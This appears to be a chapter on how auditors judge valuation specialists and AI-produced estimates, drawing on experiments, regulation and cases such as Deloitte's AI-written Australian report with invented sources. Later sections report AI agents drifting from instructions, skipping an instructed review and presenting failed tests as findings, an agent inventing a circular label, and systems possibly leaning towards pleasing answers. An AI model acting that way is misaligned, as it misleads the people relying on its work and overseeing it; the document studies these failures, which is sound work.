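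The argument for requiring auditors to have some valuation knowledge is that without it they may not know which facts matter. They may know that the business's largest customer can leave at ninety days' notice but not see that this affects the valuation. They may receive a memo with six caveats, follow up the five easy ones and dismiss the one that would change the value. Griffith and Hammersley traced many of the problems between auditors and specialists to this lack of knowledge.

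The same difficulty can arise before the specialist begins work. Collins and colleagues describe how government scientists responded when the Chernobyl accident contaminated pastures in the English county of Cumbria. The scientists treated the contamination as a question of how radioactive material behaves in soil and vegetation. This left out the sheep farmers, who knew things about sheep on those hills that the scientists did not. Collins and colleagues argue that deciding which expertise a problem requires is itself a technical judgment. An audit team makes that judgment when it decides whether to use a specialist and what to ask.

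An audit team could instead buy the specialist's conclusion as a finished product. Collins and colleagues describe research groups that buy data analysis or literature reviews this way. The supplier does not need to understand the research, but the buyers must know enough about the supplier's work to fit it into their own. Scientists often have this knowledge because the purchased work is general science, but accountants cannot assume that they have it for valuation.

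The case for auditors having some valuation knowledge is stronger, because what they know about the company helps the valuation only if someone connects the two. Specialists could sometimes do this, but those Griffith interviewed had little auditing experience, and such specialists may not know what to ask about the company. Auditors therefore need to discuss a valuation well enough to see where the facts they know would change it, though they need not build one themselves.

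The auditor's position is also harder than that of Collins, who once argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, about whether its detectors would work. Collins held his own, but he did not think this gave him a say in the decision, because Barish was responsible for it and Collins's opinion had no consequences. An audit partner is responsible for the decision, yet usually has less technical knowledge than the specialist.

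### An exchange about a discount rate

In that argument, in 2000, Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already come close to the low noise that LIGO needed, and that the extra length of the 4-kilometre detectors would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector, which the large detectors would need. It had not. Collins also asked whether the new arrangement could bring new sources of noise, and Barish agreed that it could, although he considered such noise a matter of engineering. Collins did not win the argument, but he found an assumption in Barish's reasoning without doing any calculations.

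A partner might do the same with the invented impairment example. Suppose the appraiser arrives at the 10% discount rate by assuming that a buyer would finance 80% of the business with shareholders' money and 20% with debt. Shareholders want a return of 11.5%, and the debt costs 4% after tax:

discount rate = 0.8 × 11.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 10%

The 11.5% consists of a 4% return on safe government bonds and an extra return for risk. Investors want 6% extra for holding shares in general, and the appraiser multiplies this by 1.25 because shares in similar companies rise and fall 1.25 times as much as the market.

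The partner asks how much debt the similar companies have, and the appraiser says almost none. The partner then asks whether a beta of 1.25 is still right for a business with 20% debt, since debt makes shares riskier because lenders get paid first. With a common adjustment and a tax rate of 25%, the beta rises to about 1.48, and shareholders would want a return of about 12.9%. The discount rate rises to 11.125%, the value falls to $615 million, and the company has to write off $85 million. If the appraiser replies that a buyer might not use any debt, the discount rate is 11.5% and the value falls further, to $588 million.

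The table shows which checks would probably have caught this error and three other possible problems.

| Problem | Credential check | Fluent conversation | Ability to build the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appraiser's fee depends on a high value | Yes, if it covers the fee | Perhaps | No |
| The appraiser did not adjust the 1.25 for debt | No | Yes | Yes |
| The appraiser meant to adjust it, but the spreadsheet does not | No | Unlikely | Yes |
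| The largest customer can leave at short notice | No | Yes, if the auditor knows the contract | No |

The appraiser in this example could pass the credential check by being well qualified, experienced and independent of the company. Good credentials make such a mistake less likely, but the auditor cannot tell from them whether the appraiser has made it in this estimate.

If the partner asks whether the spreadsheet adjusts for debt and the appraiser mistakenly says it does, the partner has asked the right question but received a wrong, convincing answer. Someone able to build the model could recalculate the risk figure from the share prices and get 1.48 instead of 1.25. The audit firm's valuer can do this for the partner, but only if the agreed work includes it. A valuer asked only whether 10% falls within a reasonable range might never open that part of the spreadsheet.

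Even an expert valuer could calculate the correct discount rate for similar companies without learning that this business may lose its largest customer. An auditor who has read that customer's contract can raise the risk. The two then have to decide whether to include it in the forecast or the discount rate, since including it in both would count it twice. That decision requires the auditor's knowledge of the company and enough shared vocabulary for the two to discuss it.

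### Evidence of interactional expertise

Collins and Evans suggest judging a claim to interactional expertise by asking whether the person could, at least in principle, pass an imitation game and, if not, which questions they would fail. They also ask how much time the person has spent talking with the field's specialists and whether the person can tell which publications those specialists take seriously.

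Collins's account of his argument with Barish suggests a more practical test. Just before reporting his question about power recycling, Collins asked readers what they would say next. He told them that anyone who could not think of an equally good reply had less interactional expertise than he did, however well they had followed the explanation.

An audit firm could show its partners the exchange about the discount rate, up to the point where the appraiser justifies the 1.25, and ask each of them what they would ask next. Valuers could take the same test, and other valuers could mark all the answers without knowing who wrote them. The mistakes would be more informative than the marks. For example, a partner who does well on goodwill but cannot discuss stock options might be a good choice to audit a company with many acquisitions, and a poor one for a technology company that pays its staff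 in options.

Another sign is knowing what practitioners ignore. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his disputed early detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Other gravitational-wave physicists ignored it, but an outsider could not have known to do so from the paper alone. Similarly, an auditor might file an industry forecast as good evidence for 3% growth without knowing that valuers consider its publisher unreliable. An auditor who knew this would give the forecast less weight.

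Auditors need to spend time with valuers, but that time alone is little evidence that they can judge valuers' work. Collins spent about ten years among physicists, and Collins and Evans put the usual time for fieldworkers at one or two years. An auditor who speaks to valuers for a few hours each busy season gets much less practice. Collins and Evans do not accept classroom teaching as a substitute for immersion, which fits Griffith's experience as an auditor. Few partners could manage long immersion in valuation, actuarial work and petroleum engineering, so an audit firm may have to choose partners by the estimates they can discuss.

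An auditor's confidence is weaker evidence that they can question a valuer's work. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a science when they do not, and a well-written appraisal report could have the same effect on an audit partner. Experiments that rely on auditors' own reports of their expertise, like the one with 68 auditors, cannot distinguish auditors who can question a valuer from those who only feel able to.

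Real audits could provide better evidence if firms kept the first drafts of specialists' memos and a record of what auditors asked about them. A reviewer could then see whether an auditor's questions led a valuer to test something new or a company to change its figure. Firms would need to repeat this check during an auditor's career, since Collins and Evans suspect that people who know a field only through its language lose their grasp of it when they stop talking to its practitioners.

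## How auditors respond to estimates produced by AI

An audit partner who cannot check a valuer's model can at least question the valuer. Audit firms have been building software that does part of the valuer's work, and when software produces an estimate, there may be nobody to question. Researchers began studying how auditors respond to these estimates before most auditors had used such a system. In most of the experiments, the system's estimate differs from the client's, and the researchers measure how large a correction the auditor recommends.

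### When the system contradicts the client

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors identical evidence against a client's estimate and changed only its source. The abstract reports smaller corrections when the evidence came from the firm's AI system, particularly if the client had used relatively objective inputs. The figures below come from an earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the client's process as more or less "structured" rather than its inputs as more or less objective.

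The participants were 170 senior auditors from the Big Four, with four years of experience on average. Only 4% had worked with an AI system on an audit. In the case, a bank had estimated its loan losses, and the audit firm's own grading of the loans suggested that the bank's earnings were $28 million too high. The dispute was about property prices. Many appraisals of the buildings securing the loans were out of date, and both sides agreed that prices had risen since. The audit firm updated the values with three price indices, while the bank used only the two most favourable to it. Management was confident in its method and preferred not to change the figure.

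Some auditors read that the firm's valuation group had graded the loans, while others read that an AI system called Amadeus had. The researchers described the accuracy and reliability of both sources in the same words and said the firm approved of both. They also varied whether the bank applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way or had its loan officers and credit analysts use their own judgment and a variety of methods. The table shows the average correction auditors recommended, in millions of dollars, out of a possible 28.

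| How the bank updated its property values | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgment, various methods | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Market data, one method for all loans | 19.8 | 11.2 |

The source of the evidence made little difference when the bank relied on staff judgment, but when the bank used one method throughout, auditors with evidence from the AI system recommended 43% less correction than those with evidence from people. Taken at face value, this means that an AI system that caught every such error would lead to no more correction than human specialists who caught 57% of them.

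The uniform method did not protect against bias, since changing one price index would have changed the value of every property. But auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly because the method looked orderly, whether or not the AI system had graded the loans for the audit firm. Only the auditors who had the AI system's evidence recommended smaller corrections as a result. Both groups gave similarly high ratings when asked whether their firm saw the source of their evidence as credible, so the auditors who had the AI system's evidence did not think their firm distrusted it.

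The statistical support is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who incorrectly answered a question about the source or the bank's process. With all 199 responses included, the pattern is no longer significant (one-sided p = 0.16). Excluding people who misread the case is common, but it can distort a comparison if one version of the case is easier to misread than another.

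Auditors can have good reason to prefer a human specialist. An auditor can phone a colleague, ask how sure they are and hear them hesitate, and a new system has no reputation to lose. In this case, though, every participant could see the strongest objection, which was that the bank had left out the least favourable index. That omission mattered equally whether a person or a program pointed it out.

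### Explanations, input and learning

Commerford and Holman tested whether a fuller explanation would reduce the difference. They asked 98 audit managers, who averaged almost seven years of experience, to judge an insurer's reserve for claims. The client had set aside $560 million, and the audit firm's specialist estimated $588 million. Both expected fewer accidents because people would drive less than before the pandemic, but the client expected 16% less driving and the specialist 10%.

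Again, the specialist was either a group of people or an AI system. Some managers received a memo with a brief outline of the method and assumptions. Others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the driving forecast. These are the average corrections they recommended, in millions of dollars:

| Specialist's memo | Human specialists | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief outline | 19.2 | 12.8 |
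| Outline with detailed factors | 15.7 | 16.7 |

With the brief memo, managers relied much less on the AI system than on the human specialists. With the detailed memo, the difference disappeared, because reliance on the AI system rose and reliance on the human specialists fell. Either change alone could be due to chance (one-sided p-values of 0.10 and 0.13), so the result depends on the overall pattern.

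The fall on the human side matters as much as the rise on the AI side. Managers had apparently given the human specialists some credit simply for being experts, and became more critical once they could see the reasoning. The case has no correct value, so we can't tell whether $16 million is a better answer than $19 million, but at least the managers were now responding to the forecast rather than the type of specialist.

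In *On Humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) asked participants to resolve a financial reporting dilemma as a company's chief financial officer would. Participants followed a language model's advice when it came with an explanation, but discounted it or sometimes reacted against it when it did not. They also judged the models more persuasive than people. Because a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong number as easily as for a right one, the explanations that helped in 2022 may encourage too much reliance on the systems auditors use now.

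Another possible remedy is to let auditors contribute to the estimate, since they may be more willing to use a result they helped to make. Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024), in *Control issues*, studied how providing input to an AI system affects auditors' reliance on its fair value estimates, and linked reliance to how much control auditors feel they have.

However, the estimate may contain less new information if the auditor chooses its inputs. In the impairment example, an AI system using its own growth assumption of 2.5% would value the business at $667 million, and the company would have to write off $33 million. If the auditor instead enters management's 3% growth rate, the system returns the client's figure of $714 million. The auditor might trust this estimate more than the first one, although it provides no independent evidence about growth. An audit firm that wants both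 reliance and independence could have the system produce one estimate before the auditor enters anything and another afterward, and keep both in the file.

Auditors' reliance on an algorithm also depends on how it is described. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023), auditors compared a client's value for a patent with a different value from their firm's algorithm. Some auditors read that the algorithm could learn from new information, and others that it was static. Some also read economic news that made a key input to the valuation very uncertain. Under high uncertainty, auditors recommended larger corrections if the algorithm could learn than if it was static. Uncertainty reduced their reliance on the static algorithm but not on the one that could learn.

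A second experiment found the same preference among people acting as accounting managers. They estimated a patent's value, saw the algorithm's figure and could then revise their estimates. Ulla's school, Gies Business (2025), reports that these participants were business graduates recruited online, and quotes her conclusion that "how you describe features of the AI system does make a difference".

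Auditors gave more weight to the learning algorithm because of how the case described it, which firms can take as advice on how to introduce a tool but also as a warning. A system that learns from past data is not necessarily better in unusual conditions, when the past is a poor guide. It can also be harder to audit, because a reviewer who reruns a January valuation in March may get a different answer if the system has kept learning. The reviewer will need to know which version the team used.

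### When a human specialist relies on AI

In practice, valuers may use AI for part of their work rather than be replaced by it. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on this arrangement with highly experienced auditors. Management proposed an aggressive discount rate, and the audit firm's valuation specialist pointed this out. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version of the case, and only the specialist's reliance on AI differed, between higher and lower.

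Before the case, the auditors ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their weakest skill and others about their strongest. Those who wrote about their weakest skill discounted the advice much more heavily when it relied on AI and thought the specialist less competent, but those who wrote about their strongest skill did neither. In the second experiment, the strongest-skill group gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group did. The neutral group had described what they saw on their commute, according to Moone (2026), writing for the researchers' university.

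The researchers conclude that some resistance to AI is self-protection. Audit firms tell experienced people that they need digital skills, and those people defend their sense of competence by finding fault with advice that depends on such skills. A survey by Caseware, an audit software company, suggests a different explanation, as 88% of auditors thought AI tools could undermine professional judgment. Auditors can have good reasons for that view and still apply it unevenly, depending on how confident they feel.

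In these experiments, discounting the advice meant accepting management's aggressive rate. Distrust of AI, which auditors often describe as professional scepticism, therefore made them less sceptical of the client. Peecher and colleagues suggest that firms pair AI training with reminders of what auditors already do well. These reminders would help when the advice is good, as it was by design here. The experiments did not test whether they also make auditors more willing to accept bad advice from a specialist who relies on AI, which a firm should want to know before adopting them.

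Moone adds that the researchers recruited auditors through several large firms in the Netherlands and had them answer on paper, in person, which is better than an online survey that people fill in between meetings. But these studies are older than their publication dates suggest. A version of this paper was circulating in 2023, and Ulla and Commerford had their results by December of that year, although their paper did not appear in a journal until 2025. Auditors who now use a language model every week may react differently.

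### Evidence of too much reliance

Regulators have worried for longer that auditors might rely too much on advanced technology, and a PCAOB board member warned of this as early as 2017. The experiments that found too little reliance do not contradict him, because in all of them the system, or the specialist using it, indicated that the client's figure was wrong. Accepting that meant more work and an argument with management, so discounting it was easier.

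An experiment with a different set-up found that a tool could make auditors more lenient. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a study of 84 auditors who assessed a goodwill impairment test much like the one in the running example. Management had found no impairment, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistent assumptions that made the value too high. They told some auditors that the engagement partner thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and others that the partner thought they had not been sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

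Auditors gave too much weight to evidence that goodwill was not impaired when they believed their tool was sophisticated and their partner wanted less scepticism. The effect did not appear when they believed the same tool was less sophisticated, and the tool's description made no difference when the partner wanted more scepticism. The researchers think the auditors expected a better evaluation from the partner if they reached the client's preferred conclusion with an impressive tool. If so, the auditors were using the tool to justify that conclusion, which is a different fault from believing everything it produces.

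The study examined data analytics rather than AI specifically, and its participants came from one researcher's professional network. Still, it fits with the other experiments. Auditors may discount a system's output when it causes trouble with the client and rely on it when it supports the answer someone senior wants. Griffith's interviewees treated human specialists in a similar way. None of the experiments described here tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving auditors the same system with the same accuracy, having it approve some overstated values and reject others, and comparing how much the auditors rely on it in each case.

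Another worry is how long-term use of AI affects auditors. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments in which auditors either complete a loan-loss task themselves or prompt a generative AI system to do it. The researchers would then measure the auditors' motivation and their judgment on a later task. They predict that both will suffer, because auditors who hand over the analysis feel less competent and less in control. The proposal has no results yet. If the prediction is right, an AI tool could estimate loan losses very well and still harm the audit, because the auditor would put less effort into the next estimate.

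Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms deal with the risks of skill loss, complacency and automation bias (the tendency to favour a computer's answer). The firms restricted where staff could use AI tools, kept the tools visible and trained junior auditors. This does not show that these policies work.

Researchers have also begun to study AI systems acting as auditors. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether language-model agents that make audit judgments respond to social pressure, as human auditors do. This matters for estimates because an agent that gives in to an insistent partner would be a poor check on that partner.

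### What the tools do now

Most public information about AI in audits comes from the firms that build or sell it. The tool closest to a valuation specialist is Deloitte's Omnia DNAV, which Ulla and Commerford describe from the firm's publications. It helps auditors of investment funds by flagging high-risk areas, checking key inputs and producing independent valuations. In 2016, KPMG announced work on a system to grade commercial loans, the task that the fictional Amadeus performs. Holmstrom and Peters list other tools from the firms' statements, including a Deloitte chatbot that researches accounting questions and KPMG platforms that assess a client's risks. These tools support work on estimates but do not produce valuations.

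KPMG in Norway told the Norwegian School of Economics, in *Accelerating the use of AI in auditing*, that AI agents introduced in 2025 can carry out whole audit tasks. The agents review all transactions, read contracts and supporting documents, and look for obligations that the accounts may not reflect properly. The firm sees particular value in audits of shipbuilding and infrastructure projects, where the year's revenue depends on the estimated cost of completing the project. It also says that its auditors are "always in the loop", which could mean that they check every contract the agents flag or that they approve long lists of items with little review.

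Independent evidence is broader and less informative about estimates. Holmstrom and Peters cite Fedyk and colleagues (2022), who found that audit firms' investment in AI was associated with better audits, lower fees and fewer human auditors. That study measured investment using employees' CVs and audit quality using restatements, which miss undiscovered errors. It covers years before generative AI.

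Companies use AI too. Ulla and Commerford report that financial companies are developing systems to forecast cash flows and that other companies have used AI to predict demand. The best evidence that AI can improve an estimate comes from Ding and colleagues (2020), who found that machine learning predicted insurance losses better than insurers' managers did in most of the lines of business they examined. This comparison is possible because insurers eventually learn what the claims cost. Such a comparison is rarely possible for a patent or a private business.

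The Wisconsin School of Business gives the example of a warranty estimate, where machine learning could draw on online reviews and customer feedback that the company's current model ignores. It adds that AI, unlike an employee, has no motive to be optimistic. But the manager who runs the system may have one, and can choose its data and instructions or run it again. Suppose the business in the impairment example is really worth $650 million, and that an AI system's estimates vary around that figure from run to run with a standard deviation of $32.5 million. A single run would be right on average, but if the manager runs the system ten times and reports the highest result, the reported figure would average $700 million, just enough to avoid a write-down. An auditor who receives only that figure would need to ask how many other estimates the system produced.

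### What regulators ask and who is responsible

In July 2024, the PCAOB's staff published what audit firms and companies had told them about generative AI. Firms said they used it mainly for administration and research, such as drafting memos and searching their own guidance, although some were investing in tools for planning and testing. They said that the people who used a tool remained responsible for the work, and that supervisors reviewed that work at least as closely as any other. The paper sets no rules, and its description of current use is already out of date because KPMG introduced AI agents a year later.

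The PCAOB had changed its rules on technology a month earlier. The amendments cover tests in which auditors use software to analyse electronic data, and apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They apply to such software in general and set no separate requirements for AI. According to *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, the PCAOB's acting chair warned in December 2025 that relying too much on AI threatens professional scepticism.

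In June 2025, the UK's FRC published guidance on AI in audits. The guidance contains a worked example and advice on how much firms should document about their AI tools, and it creates no new requirements. An accompanying review of how the six largest firms approve new tools found that they did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality, even though some firms promote AI as a way to improve audits.

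ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, lists automation bias among the things that can impair an auditor's scepticism. The IAASB also has guidance on overreliance on technology, cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026). The guidance's title names two sources of the risk, the auditor's own automated tools and information from the company's systems. Experiments have concentrated on the auditor's tools, but an auditor who accepts a client's AI-produced forecast because it looks precise is also relying too much on technology.

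None of these rules treats an AI system as a specialist. The PCAOB's definition covers only people and firms, and the international definition covers individuals and organisations. The international standards class software as a technological resource, and the engagement partner must be satisfied that the team has suitable resources, including people and methods, and uses them properly. The partner is equally responsible for the opinion whether a valuer or an AI system tested the estimate.

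The classification still matters in practice. The American rules on assessing a valuer's skill and dividing up the work do not fit an AI system that does the same job. The firm approves the tool centrally, probably long before the audit, and the audit team must work out whether it suits the client's type of business. The general duties to supervise the work and obtain enough evidence still apply, but they are less specific about what the auditor has to ask.

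When a company's estimate is produced with AI, the audit rules that apply depend on who uses the system. If the finance staff produce the $714 million with an AI system, it is the company's estimate, and the auditor tests it as usual. If an outside appraiser uses the same system, the rules on company specialists also apply. A vendor that sells automated valuations may itself count as a specialist, or as a pricing service if it prices securities.

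The auditor has to evaluate the method behind an estimate, including one produced with AI. An appraiser who accepted a 10% discount rate from an AI system, rather than choosing it, may be able to explain only why the rate looks reasonable, which the auditor could have done without an appraiser. If nobody can show how the system arrived at the rate, the auditor can still develop an independent expectation, but the audit firm's valuers should not use the same system to do it.

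## Applying audit practice to AI-produced analyses

Like engagement partners, managers and officials may have to accept work they could not have done, such as a market forecast from an AI system or a consultant's report that an AI system helped to write. In an AI-produced analysis, the system carries out the substantive steps and a person then decides whether to rely on the result. Auditors have written rules for deciding whether to rely on a valuer's work, and inspectors have recorded how auditors break them. Much of this carries over to AI, but some of it depends on the valuer being a person with a licence and a reputation.

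### A government report with invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers, for example by pausing their benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited three nonexistent academic works and included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a press article.

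Christopher Rudge, a law lecturer at the University of Sydney, found the errors. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* reports that he also found advice that contradicted the research cited for it. A journalist asked the department about the errors, and emails that DEWR later released show that a senior official asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the same day. In October the department published a new version that removed more than a dozen of the false references and footnotes. It corrected the text again in February 2026, according to DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Deloitte admitted that it had used AI, apologised to the head of the department and refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the price.

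Anyone could have caught the invented references by looking them up, which takes minutes and requires no knowledge of welfare law. PCAOB inspectors describe similar failures, such as auditors who filed an appraiser's report without evaluating it. Advice that contradicts its own sources is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to read and understand the sources.

Removing false references also doesn't repair the argument that relied on them. If a recommendation stays the same after its sources are removed, either other evidence supports it or nothing does. PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes Rudge as saying that nobody could trust the recommendations, given how Deloitte had produced the analysis. The false references alone can't prove that, but the department had paid for assurance and could no longer tell how much it had received.

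Rudge could find the errors only because the department had published the report. Outside experts never see most of the analyses that companies commission for their own use, and no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects them.

### Which audit steps carry over

| Audit step | With an AI-produced analysis | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope | Write down the question, the permitted sources and who checks what | The system may drift from its instructions |
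| Test the data | Trace figures and quotations to their sources | Little, except that there is more to trace |
| Evaluate assumptions and method | Ask whether the assumptions make sense together | The explanation may not show how the answer arose |
| Assess competence | Test the system on similar cases with known answers | The provider may change the system |
| Assess objectivity | Find out who ran it, how often and with what instructions | It has no fee at stake but may lean towards pleasing answers |
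| Develop an independent expectation | Make a separate estimate before reading the system's | A second system may share the first one's errors |
| Look for contrary evidence | Ask for the strongest case against the conclusion | The objections may come in no order of importance |

A written scope for an AI system serves the same purpose as the agreement between auditors and their valuation specialists, but only a person can take responsibility for a task. A named person therefore still needs to check any work the scope leaves to the system, such as choosing the data.

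Competence may be easier to assess in an AI system than in an appraiser. A reviewer can have the system value fifty businesses that later sold and compare its estimates with the sale prices, a test few appraisers would agree to take. The sales must be too recent for the system to have learned the prices in training, and the businesses must resemble the one in question. The results apply only to the version tested. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (Litvak, 2026) lists the dates on which each AI model was run because some providers update a model without changing its name.

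An AI system may not be neutral, even though it earns no fee from a high valuation. Developers commonly train these systems on human feedback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if developers count users' approval as success, the systems can learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. This argument is based on incentives, not measurement, so a reviewer should test the particular system.

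In the impairment example, the carrying amount of $700 million does not affect what a buyer would pay. A reviewer could have the system run the valuation three times with the same forecast, using carrying amounts of $600 million, $700 million and $800 million. If the values rise with the carrying amount, the system is biased towards the answer that avoids a write-down. The same test would not work on an appraiser, who would remember the first valuation.

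Rerunning an analysis with a changed input can also test the explanation given for the result. A language model can give a textbook reason for a number that it reached in some other way. If the stated method was to divide $50 million by the gap between a 10% discount rate and 3% growth, raising the discount rate to 10.5% should give $667 million. If the rerun gives $705 million, the system did not use that formula, or did not use it alone. The test would not reveal the implausible 30% return on new investment, because every run would use the same forecast.

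### What a licence and liability add

An appraiser's signature, like a broker's binding quote, gives some assurance because the person behind it stands to lose if the figure is wrong. An appraiser can lose clients over a bad valuation, and KPMG's partner on the Miller Energy audit lost the right to audit public companies for at least two years. An AI system has no money, licence or career to lose, so its confidence doesn't provide the same assurance.

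The Australian department could demand an explanation from Deloitte, and it received an apology and a partial refund. The apology (Deloitte, 2025) carries a standard notice that a professional scheme limits the firm's liability, but the firm still had a reason to check the report before sending it. When a company's own staff use an AI system, only the people who prompted it and those who approved the result have such a reason. The company has to decide in advance which of them will be accountable for the result.

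### An AI agent's research, graded by people who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent worked on one question, ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers, a review that few organisations could afford. Because the graders had spent months on the same questions, they started with an independent expectation.

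The agents did nearly all of the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing set-ups and wrote complete papers, with code that reproduced every result. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which its grader called "a huge leap".

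A reviewer who only traced the numbers and reran the code would probably have found little wrong. The evidence did not justify the conclusion, and a valuation can fail in the same way even when each assumption has support. The graders saw this because they knew what a convincing test would have looked like.

The agents also drifted from their instructions. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both exceeded the page limit, and one skipped the paid AI review that the researchers had told it to get. A reviewer with the original instructions could have noticed all of this without knowing any machine learning.

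Throughout the work, AI reviewers raised many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. When one outside reviewing tool recommended acceptance, both agents gave its verdict too much weight. An auditor with a memo of six caveats has the same difficulty telling fatal flaws from minor ones. For each objection, a reviewer can ask whether the conclusion would still hold if the objection were right.

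The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### Why a second AI check may add little

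AI reviewers are inexpensive, so a company may have a system check its own work several times, but the repeat checks may add little. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The best single system found 71. Three reviewers who each independently found 71% of the errors would together find about 98%, but running the same model three times turned up no errors that the first run had missed.

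Using different models helped much more. Together, models from three developers found 91 of the 100 errors, and two commercial reviewing tools brought the total to 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. A valuation that never mentions the largest customer's right to leave has the same kind of flaw. Listing what an analysis should contain before reading it helps reviewers notice what is missing.

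*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification* (2026) examined agents that check their own work. On average, the checks raised an error for 61% of wrong answers and passed 90% of right ones, so a clean check is about 2.3 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one (0.90 / 0.39). By the rule Goldman uses for agreement between experts, a clean check raises a 50% chance of being right to 70%, which makes it useful evidence but weaker than the word "verified" implies.

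### What experts and novices catch

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Observations of people at work are less reassuring.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data did not show who had left. The agent usually invented a "left the company" label from some of the variables and then predicted the label from the same variables. The model's accuracy was about 90% or more, but this measured only how well it predicted the invented label.

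Of the 15 people who produced a model, 11 built one with this circularity. None of the 11 noticed, although four counted as experts. Only two participants, both data scientists, spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it. As with the 30% return, every step looked normal and the fault was in how the steps fitted together.

The participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without using AI. More than half caught most of the flaws visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with its evidence. For example, nobody objected to an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean, even though the reported correlations were about −0.005, which is practically zero.

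Expertise helped only when people used it. Experts averaged 51% on questions about the analysis they had just produced, against 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time to read the result. People who trusted AI more were more confident in their work, but their work was no better. Seven of the 12 novices took a smaller part in the work than they had said they usually do, and none took a larger one. This is a reason to discount surveys in which people describe their own checking. The study is small, comes from one company and relies on people's own ratings of their expertise, so the researchers treat its findings as hypotheses.

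Even in their own fields, specialists do not check unfamiliar claims well. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI research reports on questions they had proposed themselves. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. About four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80% if claims were graded only as supported or unsupported.

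The specialists then went through three rounds in which an AI agent disputed an existing verdict and gave its evidence, and they decided which side was right. Their score rose to 90.9%. Specialists who had been wrong when the agent was right switched to the right answer 80% of the time, and those who had been right when the agent was wrong kept their answer 83% of the time. Part of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again, but the specialists were not just agreeing with the agent. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the agent's.

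Reviewers may notice an error and still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, slightly more than the 17% where it was right. The auditors in Griffith's experiment similarly recognised a biased estimate and accepted it anyway.

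### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

These studies could measure reviewers because someone knew where the errors were. An organisation can do the same with its own reviewers. Suppose an AI system has written a long market analysis. A colleague makes a copy, plants 20 errors in it and keeps a list. The reviewer, who doesn't know which errors are planted, finds 12 of them and 9 genuine ones. The detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. If the reviewer also found 60% of the genuine errors, then

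genuine errors in total = 9 / 0.60 = 15

genuine errors missed = 15 − 9 = 6

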